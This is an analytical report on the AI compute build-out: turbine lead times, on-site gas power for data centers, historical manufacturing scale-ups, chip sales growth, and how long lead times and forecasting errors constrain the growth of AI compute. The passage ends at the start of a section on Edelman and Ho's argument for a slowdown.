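Siemens Energy executives have given several answers about how long customers must wait for the company's equipment. In August the finance chief said lead times across the company were three years or more, Utility Dive reported. In June the head of investor relations said the company was booked out until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). In April a regional sales vice president for large power equipment said the company was taking American orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Womack (2026), in *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*.

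These figures can all be true because the wait depends heavily on turbine size. Siemens Energy has raised its capacity for medium-sized turbines from about 50 units a year to 80 since fiscal 2025 and is aiming for 100, but its extra capacity for large turbines only starts to arrive in fiscal 2027. A company-wide average therefore combines a shorter wait for medium turbines with a longer one for large turbines. Noble puts the wait at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for small ones. Of the turbines ordered in 2025, 70% were small, at under 100 megawatts. The most advanced large models made up 14% of the units but more than half of the capacity.

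The length of the wait for a turbine depends on whether it is counted from the reservation or the firm order. Siemens Energy says it turns reservations into firm orders within six to 12 months on average. A customer who reserved a slot in early 2025, signed the order in early 2026 and gets the turbine in early 2029 has waited three years from the order but four from the reservation, when it first paid. A new customer who signs the same contract today is placed behind those already waiting.

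Turbine waits also vary by region. Mitsubishi told investors in August that projects then under discussion would typically get their turbines in 2030 or 2031. But the head of its power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was already signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Saudi Arabia has ordered more turbines than any country except the United States. Some Gulf governments are buying now for plants they want after 2030, so part of the longer wait may be the customers' choice.

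GE Vernova says a heavy-duty turbine may need another 18 months of site work after it ships, so machines due to leave the factory in 2030 or 2031 would enter service in 2032 or 2033. Paraskova (2026) reports in *U.S. power boom triggers global gas turbine shortage* that BloombergNEF put the time for a new combined-cycle plant at five years in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023. That figure covers the whole plant, so comparing it with a turbine maker's delivery date makes the maker look slower than it is.

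Some buyers can get turbines sooner. Siemens Energy says customers pay extra for faster delivery, especially for data centers, because speed matters more to them than efficiency. Others buy from smaller manufacturers. In July 2026 the Italian company Ansaldo Energia announced the sale of eight 78-megawatt turbines to Pacifico Energy, a developer of data center power in Texas, with the first deliveries due in 2027. The purchase carries some risk because Ansaldo had been out of the American generation market for more than 30 years and has yet to show that it can service its machines there.

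### Why turbine makers expand slowly

BloombergNEF finds that gas turbine production is now limited less by final assembly than by what comes before it, including the supply of blades, forgings, special alloys, generators and skilled labor. The blades are the hardest part to make. The first rows sit in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so foundries cast each of these blades as a single crystal of nickel alloy, form cooling channels inside it around a ceramic core, and add a heat-resistant coating. According to Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out*, the big turbine makers rely mainly on two companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, for many of these parts.

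New foundries could enter the business, but Noble warns that bringing in suppliers too quickly can hurt quality and shorten the life of components. A broken blade can wreck the turbine, so buyers are cautious. Existing foundries also supply the aerospace and defense industries, which compete for parts with makers of small turbines derived from jet engines.

Spare parts also take up manufacturing capacity. GE Vernova has 130 of its largest model running and another 195 under contract, and each needs a major overhaul about every four years when it runs around the clock. Siemens Energy is adding casting capacity in Tampa, Florida, but says the vast majority of those parts will go to turbines already in service. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that the company had made substantial progress on castings and forgings, which had been a major concern six to nine months earlier.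 He still expected several quarters of supply problems as production rose.

GE Vernova began hiring and training workers about a year before it raised output from 15 gigawatts a year to 20, so that they could learn beside experienced staff. It had installed 325 new production machines by July 2026 and expected nearly 400 by the end of the year. Castings due in 2027 will support the rise to 24 gigawatts in 2028. The company therefore needs about two years to add 4 gigawatts of yearly output and about four years to add 10, even though it is putting the machines into factories it already owns. A chipmaker needs about four years for a new fab.

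Manufacturers have found some quicker ways to raise output. Mitsubishi used to assemble turbines in the order customers bought them, so it often had to switch between models. It now plans to build five to ten of the same model in a row. GE Vernova (2025) told investors in December that it could add 2 gigawatts of output at its French factory by building an older 90-megawatt model, which burns more fuel per unit of electricity but needs no new investment. Like TSMC's conversion of old production lines, these measures can add output only until the existing factories are full.

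The makers also remember their last expansion. American developers ordered huge numbers of turbines around 2000, and when the boom collapsed, the industry had too many factories. Demand fell again in the 2010s. In late 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, and Siemens announced about 6,900, mostly in related divisions. Gas turbines were still "dead" in 2022 and 2023, according to an industry figure quoted in Power Magazine's *Gas Power's Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch*. Modern Power Systems reports that most makers had been promoting their wind, hydrogen and other low-carbon products when the AI orders came.

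In October 2025, Strazik still saw no justification for expanding output beyond 20 gigawatts a year, Utility Dive reported. Nine months later, after GE Vernova's orders and reservations had almost doubled, he announced a plan for 30. A BNP Paribas analyst quoted by Jaffe thinks the expansion will depend on firming up future orders. If GE Vernova had committed to 30 gigawatts in October 2025, some of the extra output might have arrived in 2029.

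Forecasts of demand differ enough to justify some hesitation. Siemens Energy expects a market of 110 to 120 gigawatts a year. Mitsubishi expects an average of about 70 gigawatts a year over the next five years, which is close to what factories can already make. If Mitsubishi is right and manufacturers carry out the expansions BloombergNEF has counted, nearly a third of the world's turbine manufacturing capacity could be surplus by 2030, though the present backlog would keep factories busy for a while. BloombergNEF lists weaker AI demand, construction delays and cheaper batteries among the possible causes of a glut.

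Turbine makers benefit from the shortage through higher prices. Noble reports that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, and Bruch says Siemens Energy puts value ahead of volume. But the makers also earn money for years after a sale. Siemens Energy expects about €400 million of service work over the lifetime of each gigawatt it sells, so losing an order to a rival costs it much more than the price of the turbine. Customers could reduce the makers' risk by signing long supply contracts, as one expert suggested to Semafor in March 2025. Slot reservations already reduce some of that risk, and GE Vernova says customers' down payments will fund its whole expansion.

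### How xAI powered Colossus

With on-site generation, a data center makes its own electricity, either permanently or until its grid connection is ready. In 2024, xAI (now SpaceXAI) built its Colossus data center in a disused factory in Memphis. The local grid could supply only part of the power, so the company brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines. These need little site work beyond a gas pipe and electrical connections, which helps explain how Colossus opened in about four months.

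The permits led to a longer dispute. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, took aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. None had an air permit. The county health department had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without one. Residents and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected that the turbines were polluting neighborhoods that already had poor air.

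In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts. The company had kept its data center running during the dispute, which limited how many turbines it could keep but didn't delay the opening. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that treats trailer-mounted turbines as stationary sources of pollution, which makes the county's argument much harder to use again.

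By then SpaceXAI was already using the same approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it generates power for Colossus 2. Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 turbines there in March 2026, and the NAACP has sued over turbines that ran there without a permit. A company copying the Memphis schedule today would have to get its permit first, which in a state like New Jersey could take longer than construction.

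Public opposition may make permits harder to get. On November 3, 2026, American voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Arshad 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). Some states now require data centers to bring their own power, so a developer may have to build a power plant where neighbors don't want one.

### Other machines, and what the power costs

Turbines derived from jet engines are the quickest permanent option to install. GE Vernova says one can be running about six months after the machine becomes available. Developers also use reciprocating engines, which are similar to truck engines but larger and usually produce 2 to 20 megawatts each. An operator can switch them on and off individually as demand changes, but a gigawatt takes at least 50 engines, all of which need maintenance.

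Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that hold up air permits. In 2025 Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, delivered a system to an Oracle data center in 55 days. But the company could then make only about 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year, and planned to reach 2 by the end of 2026.

On-site power generally costs more than grid power. American industrial customers paid an average of between 8 and 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Suppose the owner of a simple-cycle plant pays Noble's $3,000 per kilowatt, wants a 9% return, uses 80% of the capacity and buys gas at $4 per million British thermal units. At the efficiency of Ansaldo's 78-megawatt turbine, fuel costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, and maintenance might add 1 cent. The cost of building the plant, spread over 20 years, adds about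 5 cents, for a total of 10. If the owner needs the plant for only five years, until a grid connection is ready, the building cost adds 11 cents and the total is 16. A site without a grid connection also needs spare units for when a turbine fails, which raises the cost further.

Even the higher figure is affordable for an AI company. A campus with a gigawatt of computing equipment uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it runs constantly, so an extra 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds nearly $800 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that the campus's servers and networks cost $26 billion. If they last five years, they lose over $5 billion in value every year, whether or not they have power. Paying the premium for a year therefore costs slightly less than leaving them idle for two months. The trade would be less attractive for an ordinary factory, because electricity is a larger part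 of its total costs.

### How much on-site power is running?

Developers have planned far more on-site power than they have put into operation. Pacifico's largest project, GW Ranch in western Texas, has a state permit for up to 7.65 gigawatts of generation from small and large gas turbines. Pacifico also plans 1.8 gigawatts of batteries and up to 750 megawatts of solar there. It says the first power could flow in early 2027. It plans to install up to 1 gigawatt in 2028 and to pass 5 gigawatts by 2031, so even on its own schedule the project will take four years or more to use most of its permit.

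Pacifico plans 432 megawatts of gas generation and 80 megawatts of batteries at Fort Spunky, its other announced site in Texas. The company expects to deliver more than 450 megawatts to data centers there in 2028. That is more than the gas units can produce, and batteries only store power, so the company will have to add generation or lower its target.

Together with Project Jupiter's 2.45 gigawatts in New Mexico and the 360-megawatt gas plant at Abilene, the two Pacifico sites total almost 11 gigawatts. Abilene is the only one of the four with a data center in operation. These are only prominent examples, but the national figures for gas plants of all kinds show a similar gap between what is planned and what is being built. Paraskova cites Global Energy Monitor, a research group, which counted 29 gigawatts under construction in the United States in January 2026 and another 159 gigawatts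 in earlier stages. S&P Global expects 85 gigawatts of gas projects to open by 2030, about half of that total.

The most ambitious estimate comes from the insurance broker Howden. Data centers took about 5% of American grid capacity in 2025. Howden calculated that to stay at that share through 2030 while growing at the current rate, they would need to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 gigawatts, from off-grid sources. Howden considers this unlikely.

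The reason is limited turbine production. BloombergNEF's figures imply that the world can make about 20 gigawatts a year of turbines smaller than the heavy-duty class, rising to about 28 by 2030. Supplying 110 gigawatts would take all of that output for four to five and a half years, and oil and gas companies, factories and small utilities buy these turbines too. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel (2025) recalled their forecast that American AI power demand would grow from about 3 gigawatts in 2023 to more than 28 by 2026, or roughly 8 gigawatts a year. If on-site turbines had to cover all of that growth, American AI companies would need about 40% of the smaller turbines the world can now make each year. Large turbines, engines and fuel cells could supply some of the power, but each has its own queue or limited production capacity.

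Developers who generate power on site therefore have to wait for turbines to be manufactured instead of for a grid connection. This is still worthwhile where the grid is crowded, since small turbines take 18 to 36 months and a connection in Northern Virginia can take seven years. But a well-run campus can have its first building ready 16 months after land clearing, so a developer who orders turbines when clearing starts may still have finished halls and no power, as Meta did with its tents at Prometheus.

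The advantage will also shrink if many developers order small turbines. These were quick to get partly because few people wanted them for steady power, but Noble now finds strong growth in orders for the 3-to-20-megawatt sizes. Companies that ordered early have gained the most. Strazik says the small machines are "buying customer time" until larger ones arrive, and many of those customers are still waiting for a heavy-duty turbine that will ship in 2030 or 2031.

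## How does the AI build-out compare with earlier manufacturing scale-ups?

A large data center takes about as long to build as an ordinary factory. A new fab takes longer, mainly because output ramps up slowly after construction, and a large gas plant ordered today will take about three times as long as an ordinary factory. Sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, close to the growth rate of American fighter production in the Second World War. About two-thirds of the recent growth comes from making more hardware and the rest from making better chips.

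### How long ordinary factories take to build

In a survey published in 1960, the economist Thomas Mayer found that new American industrial plants and additions to old ones took 22 months on average, seven for planning and 15 for construction. *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used newspaper and trade journal articles to follow new plants built by listed companies, and found that in most industries they took about two years on average from announcement to the end of construction. Montgomery used Census Bureau reports for 1961 to 1991 to estimate that American nonresidential structures took an average of 17 months to build.

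Construction times for the buildings used for AI are close to these averages. VerWey's fabs took about 22 months from the start of construction to the start of production, seven more than Mayer's plants took to build. This is partly because fabs need more time for setup, such as installing tools and running the first wafers. A well-funded developer can open its first data center building 16 months after clearing the land. The older studies leave out the ramp to full output, which takes a fab another one to two years. They also come from a time when factories rarely had to wait years for electricity.

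Koeva Brooks found that only 9% of companies delayed or abandoned their projects, whereas all five data centers due to reach a gigawatt in 2026 were late or fell short. The comparison is a little unfair to the data centers, because their dates came from outside forecasters. The 9% also depends on when the count starts. By the time a company announces a plant, it has usually chosen a site and secured funding, and it has already dropped its weaker projects. Developers of American commercial buildings abandon nearly half their projects during planning, which lasts about a year and a half for projects that go ahead.

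Economists disagree about whether bigger projects take longer. Koeva Brooks found that size generally made little difference. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, studied Indian projects worth more than about $150,000 to $300,000 and found that a project 1% larger took 0.18% longer, so one ten times the size would take about 50% longer. The median Indian project took 2.5 years, the mean was 3.5, and one in ten took at least a decade. Their sample includes public works such as irrigation canals and airport terminals, which may explain much of the difference from Koeva Brooks's sample of company plants reported in newspapers.

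Data centers look more like the plants Koeva Brooks studied, since the smaller sites in Epoch AI's database don't seem to finish sooner than the gigawatt campuses. Eight crews can work at once on a campus of eight identical buildings, so a larger project can employ more people instead of taking longer. This works as long as there are enough electricians and the substation is ready.

Fernandes and Rigato also found that companies can choose how fast to build. After 2015, audits by India's central bank forced some commercial banks to set aside more money for bad loans, and those banks lent less. Companies that depended on them started fewer new projects but finished existing ones sooner, especially those that were nearly complete. When money is scarce, a plant that earns revenue is worth more than a half-built one, so owners paid to finish faster. An older example is the Pentagon, where crews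 worked around the clock during World War II and the cost rose from a planned $35 million to $63 million.

AI companies have an even stronger reason to hurry, because they have billions of dollars tied up in idle chips. Extra spending speeds up work that more workers can share, such as pouring concrete and pulling cable, but it does much less to get a sold-out component delivered sooner. A buyer who pays extra for an early turbine slot moves ahead of another buyer, and the factory makes no more turbines than before.

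### From a working demonstration to volume production

Factory studies cover products that companies already knew how to make. Several well-known 20th-century products had to go from a laboratory demonstration to a factory, which took longer. The table gives the start and end points used to time each product, because they differ.

| Product | Count starts | Count ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ammonia | Fritz Haber's laboratory apparatus works, July 1909 | BASF's plant at Oppau, Germany, starts production, September 1913 | 4 years 2 months |
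| Nylon | Du Pont's chemists make it, February 1935 | Plant at Seaford, Delaware, opens, December 1939 | 4 years 10 months |
| Penicillin | Oxford researchers save infected mice, May 1940 | Pfizer's plant in Brooklyn opens, March 1944 | 3 years 10 months |
| American synthetic rubber | United States enters the war, December 1941 | Output passes 700,000 tons a year, 1944 | About 3 years |
| Tesla cars in Shanghai | Groundbreaking | First trial cars | 8 months |

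Ammonia took four years mostly because of the engineering. Haber's apparatus made about half a cup of liquid ammonia an hour. Carl Bosch and other engineers at the chemical company BASF then had to find a cheap catalyst, which took thousands of trials, and build reactors that could hold hot hydrogen at around 200 times atmospheric pressure. The hydrogen made the steel brittle and the first reactors burst, until Bosch put a soft-iron lining inside the steel shell. Building the first plant, at Oppau, took only about 16 months. BASF's second ammonia plant, built at Leuna during the First World War, was working in under a year.

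Nylon and penicillin followed a similar pattern. Du Pont spent more than three years learning to make nylon's ingredients and spin the fiber, then opened the Seaford plant 14 months after announcing the product. Early producers grew penicillin mold on the surface of a liquid in bottles and pans, which took up a lot of space, so engineers had to learn to grow it in deep, stirred tanks with a constant supply of sterile air. Once Pfizer could do this, it bought a Brooklyn ice factory in September 1943 and was making penicillin there by the following March. That was a little longer than xAI took to convert a factory in Memphis.

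American rubber companies had less to invent, because German chemists had worked out the main recipe for synthetic rubber more than a decade earlier. The companies still needed about three years to reach large volumes. Denain and Rivière (2026) put the build-up at four years, even with government money and wartime urgency, in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI. They probably counted to the peak in 1945.

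Tesla's Shanghai plant took only eight months partly because the company was already making the same car in California. The eight months also cover only the time to trial cars, well before the plant reached full output. Denain and Rivière use Shanghai as a guide to the fastest case. They find that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, while equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more.

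The chemical cases are most like a new generation of chip technology, which takes TSMC five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production. That is somewhat longer than ammonia or nylon took, though the TSMC figure includes time before anyone has a working demonstration. An additional 3-nanometer fab is more like Leuna, since both copy something that already worked. Such a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, several times as long as Leuna took to make its first ammonia. A state at war gave Leuna priority for labor and materials, and BASF knew how to design the most difficult equipment itself. TSMC has to wait for lithography machines from ASML, which waits for its own suppliers.

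### How fast output grew after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière also collected cases in which demand for a complex product jumped suddenly, and compared the yearly growth in output before and after each jump. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled each year.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after |
|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
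| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Small first-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |

American synthetic rubber production rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, which fits growth of 4.65-fold a year, or about 100-fold over three years. Growing that fast is easier from a tiny base. The drone figures look too low, because the same report describes Ukrainian production going from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The multiplier of 1.32 is close to the growth of world drone output, so including civilian drones may obscure the surge in military ones.

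Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock of this kind speeds up yearly growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The range leaves out rubber, where the factor was more than four, and drones, where it was about 1.2. It is based on selected cases in which producers responded well, and in several of these a government could order them to.

Sales of AI compute are growing about 2.5-fold a year. That is slower than the growth in American tank and rubber output, slightly slower than for fighters, and much faster than for Soviet tanks or modern shells. In 2023, sales grew roughly sixfold, faster than any case in the table, but from a small base. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year and about 422,000 in the last.

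Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 is higher because it includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also sees some sign that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold, and estimates that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025.

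### More chips or better chips?

The wartime multipliers measure growth in the number of machines, while the figure for AI compute measures growth in the number of calculations chips can perform. A chip company can therefore increase the compute it sells by designing a better chip, even if it makes no more chips. The table below totals Epoch AI's estimates of the chips sold in particular quarters and shows how much each total grew over a year. Rated power is the most electricity a chip is designed to draw continuously.

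| Period | Number of chips | Rated power of the chips | Compute | Compute per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fourth quarter 2022 to fourth quarter 2023 | 2.7-fold | 4.0-fold | 5.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Nvidia, third quarter 2024 to third quarter 2025 | 0.97-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| All designers tracked, third quarter 2024 to third quarter 2025 | 1.2-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.4-fold |

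Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but they had almost three times the compute. The chip count understates the growth in hardware because each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips contains two processor dies, each about as large as the single die in an H100. The number of dies rose about 1.8-fold, close to the increase in rated power. Power is therefore a better measure than the chip count of how much hardware the industry made, and it also determines how many buildings and power plants the chips need.

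On that measure, AI hardware output doubled in a year, about as fast as Soviet tank output. The rest of the growth, a factor of about 1.4, came from chips that do more calculations per watt. This gain was about the same in both periods, so the slowdown after 2023 came almost entirely from slower growth in the amount of hardware.

These estimates are for particular quarters, and a quarter in which a new chip replaces an old one can look unusually good. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts most of its estimates within about a factor of 1.5 of the true figure. Its estimates for Amazon's chips, such as 575,000 in the third quarter of 2025, are the least certain. The efficiency gain agrees with the roughly 40% a year that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware in general.

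The growth of the largest machines shows a similar split between more chips and faster ones over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Among those that ranked in the top ten when they opened, performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with about 1.6-fold from more chips and 1.6-fold from faster ones, and power needs doubled every year. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, but the doubling in power matches the sales figures.

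The trend Pilz and colleagues found also starts well before ChatGPT. Synthetic rubber output was flat until the war began, whereas the leading AI machines were already growing quickly in 2019. The boom after ChatGPT seems to have spread this growth from a few research machines to the whole industry. Between 2019 and 2025, companies' share of the compute in the data rose from 40% to 80%.

Growth in AI compute can also be divided into higher spending and better performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much, spending must be growing by about 70% a year. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending at about the same rate.

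Performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The surge of 2023 therefore came mostly from buying more chips at about the same price per calculation. In 2025, a large part of the increase came from better chips.

Weapons also improved during the war, and a late-war American fighter could have an engine twice as powerful as a 1940 model's. But that didn't let it do the work of two fighters, whereas a chip with twice the compute can replace two older ones for many jobs. Counting in H100-equivalents somewhat overstates how many older chips a new one can replace, because memory often keeps a chip below its peak speed.

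Penicillin is a closer match. Producers measured it by strength instead of weight, and they raised output with better mold strains and nutrients as well as more tanks. American production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 1,660 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. The 80-fold jump in 1944 came when deep tanks replaced bottles, and nothing in AI hardware has grown that fast. The fourfold growth in 1945 is comparable to the growth of AI compute in 2023.

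Factories and designs can also improve together in a short time. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, and the chips had twice the compute, according to Epoch AI.

Better chips reduce the construction needed per unit of compute, but the total construction needed still doubles every year. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had a combined power rating of about 2.1 gigawatts. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so that quarter's sales needed more than 4 gigawatts of data center capacity, about four campuses the size of New Carlisle.

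### Can AI companies do what wartime governments did?

The fastest growth in Denain and Rivière's table happened under governments that could redirect an economy. In February 1942 the United States stopped making civilian cars, and automakers switched to tanks, engines and aircraft parts. Military spending reached about two-fifths of American output. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI compares to 3% of American output.

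The United States also had spare labor in 1940, when about one worker in seven was unemployed. AI companies are building while skilled construction workers are scarce, and nobody can order other industries to release them.

The government also paid to build many of the largest wartime factories from scratch, including Chrysler's tank plant near Detroit and the synthetic rubber plants. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941, finished its first complete bomber there in autumn 1942, and reached its goal of one an hour only in 1944. Even in wartime, this new plant for a complicated product took about three years to reach full output, the low end of TSMC's range for a new fab.

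AI chip production also grew at first by converting existing capacity. At roughly 60 dies per wafer, Nvidia's 422,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023 would have needed about 7,000 wafers if every die had worked. TSMC shipped almost 3 million wafers that quarter, though most were for older process generations. Production lines that also made phone and computer chips could supply the extra wafers without a new fab, and advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited output more than wafers did. By 2026 AI orders had outgrown that spare capacity, and TSMC needed new fabs as well.

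Car plants are much easier to convert. Denain and Rivière put the time to refit an American assembly plant at six to ten months, and Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. But an automaker can't make leading-edge chips, because only chipmakers use EUV machines, and it couldn't cast the blades of a large gas turbine either.

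Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoid robots the world could make a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Growth rates from past shocks gave 10 million to 30 million. When they looked at factories and components instead, they judged 1.5 million to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 million to 10 million plausible. The estimates differed because factories take time to build and precision gearboxes are in short supply. Makers produce these gearboxes to tolerances of micrometers, without a cleanroom. Leading-edge chips need finer tolerances and a cleanroom, so the wartime growth rates are probably too optimistic for new chip factories.

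### Which comparison fits which part

Ordinary factories are the best guide to data center construction times. They suggest about two years from announcement to completion, or a few months to convert an existing building. Builders therefore have little time left to save, except by working around the clock or skipping parts of the building, as Meta did with its tents.

For chips, the right comparison depends on how much spare capacity existing plants have left. The 2023 surge resembled the wartime conversion of existing factories. Growth that depends on new fabs is more like Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, which took a few years to go from the decision to build to full output. Better chip designs also add to growth, an advantage tank factories did not have.

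Artillery shells are the closest precedent for gas turbines. Both are made in a few specialized factories whose owners worried that demand wouldn't last. The US Army raised its output of 155-millimeter shells from about 14,000 a month before the war in Ukraine to about 40,000 in 2025, far short of its goal of 100,000. Even so, combined American and European shell output grew about 70% a year. BloombergNEF's forecast for turbine factories implies growth of about 11% a year through 2030, slower than any case in Denain and Rivière's table. Governments promised to buy the shells, while turbine makers rely on customers' orders and deposits.

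The Big Inch, an oil pipeline that ran about 1,250 miles from Texas to Pennsylvania, is a wartime counterpart to transmission lines. Crews began laying it in August 1942, and oil reached the far end a year later. It crossed thousands of properties, but a law let the builders take the land they needed. The SunZia power line, less than half as long, took 17 years to reach construction.

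## Do long lead times slow growth, or only delay it?

A long lead time doesn't slow growth by itself. If chipmakers know that a fab takes four years to build and start it four years before they need it, output keeps growing at the same rate. Growth slows when lead times get longer as the build-out gets bigger, or when investors wait for one stage to pay off before they fund the next. When builders underestimate demand, their customers face a shortage that can last for years. AI companies have already faced such a shortage, and researchers disagree about whether growth will also slow.

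### Work in parallel, decisions in sequence

A company that started a two-year data center campus, a three-year power plant and a four-year fab on the same day would wait four years for all of them, not nine. In practice, different companies own these projects, and each tends to wait for its customer to commit before it starts. If TSMC, ASML and ASML's lens supplier, Zeiss, each took six months to act on its customer's order, Zeiss would begin expanding a year and a half after a cloud company first asked for more chips. These delays do add up, and estimates of how long a factory takes to build don't include them.

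Google seems to have lost time this way. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells supply-chain data, used such data to work out what happened and described it in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. By his account, Google raised its chip orders several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, largely to supply Anthropic, and had to explain to TSMC why it suddenly needed so many. When demand for Google's own models took off a few months later, it asked for more chips, but TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Nvidia had made firm commitments earlier and is getting most of the 3-nanometer supply.

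### When builders know how long it takes

Suppose demand for AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales have grown since 2024, and new supply takes four years to build. Builders would then have to order 39 times today's capacity now (2.5⁴ ≈ 39). With a two-year lead time they would have to order about six times today's capacity, and with a six-year lead time, 244 times.

If compute per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the hardware has to grow only about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold over four years. That is still faster than TSMC's capital budget grew in 2026.

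If builders order 39 times today's capacity this year and 2.5 times that next year, supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and the four-year lead time only delays the growth. The loss is still large, because at any given date customers have a thirty-ninth of the capacity they would have had with no wait. But the delay happens once, when the industry uses up its spare capacity and has to start building, and growth then continues at the old rate.

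### When builders guess wrong

If planners underestimate demand, long lead times can leave supply further behind each year. Suppose new supply takes three years to build, and planners expect demand to double every year but it triples. Supply then covers 67% of demand after one year, 44% after two years and 30% after three.

Planners who notice the error after the first year can't do much about the next two, because those orders are already fixed. To catch up in the fourth year, they would have to raise supply from 8 times its starting level to 81 times, a tenfold jump in one year. If they can at most triple it each year, supply will grow as fast as demand from then on but cover only 30% of it. With a one-year lead time, the same mistake would leave supply a third short of demand, and they could correct the forecast the following year.

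Demand for AI has outrun forecasts in roughly this way. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Growth in industries of that size normally slows as they get larger, so a planner in early 2024 could reasonably have expected a slowdown. Revenue is only a rough guide to hardware demand, because prices and efficiency also change, but it rose 50-fold in two years and eight months.

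Anthropic itself underestimated how much computing capacity it would need. Kim recounts in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that in December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said some competitors were "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks. Kim thinks Anthropic will suffer for its caution. In March, Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of capacity and needed well over 5 by the end of the year just to serve its new customers and keep its research going.

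A company in that position has to rent whatever is available. Patel says it costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run an H100 over five years, and that some AI labs had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent chips that were already two years old for another two or three years. Companies that signed long contracts early kept paying the old price.

### Why suppliers still hold back

If planners build for demand to triple each year and it only doubles, 70% of their capacity will be idle after three years. A supplier has to weigh that loss against the sales it would miss in a shortage.

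According to a simple rule from inventory theory, how much capacity a supplier should build depends on its profit margin as well as its demand forecast. If it earns $1 on each unit of capacity it sells and loses $1 on each idle unit, it does best to build until demand has an even chance of exceeding capacity. If it earns $4 for every $1 at risk, it should keep building until the chance of a shortage falls to one in five.

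Margins vary widely across this supply chain. Patel estimates that making a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's newest chips in a year takes about three and a half EUV machines, which cost roughly $1.2 billion. A data center of that size costs about $50 billion. ASML would pay for an idle factory, but the cloud companies and AI labs lose far more from a shortage. Patel also says that ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines have improved, so it earns little extra when they are scarce. Memory makers have raised prices steeply, which gives them a stronger reason to expand.

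TSMC also considers which customers are likely to last. Patel says it prefers to give capacity to ordinary server processors over AI chips, because it expects the server processor business to grow more slowly and more steadily.

Electricity suppliers, like turbine makers, worry that demand might evaporate. Ma's *AI's bottleneck is power*, citing Epoch AI, reports that American utilities are therefore reluctant to commit money to major transmission upgrades. Large buyers hesitate too. Ma quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a company with long-term power contracts can get trapped if very cheap energy arrives. Each side would like the other to take the risk, so both sign contracts for less than they expect to need.

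### Edelman and Ho's case for a slowdown

In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that lead times would both delay and slow the growth of AI compute.

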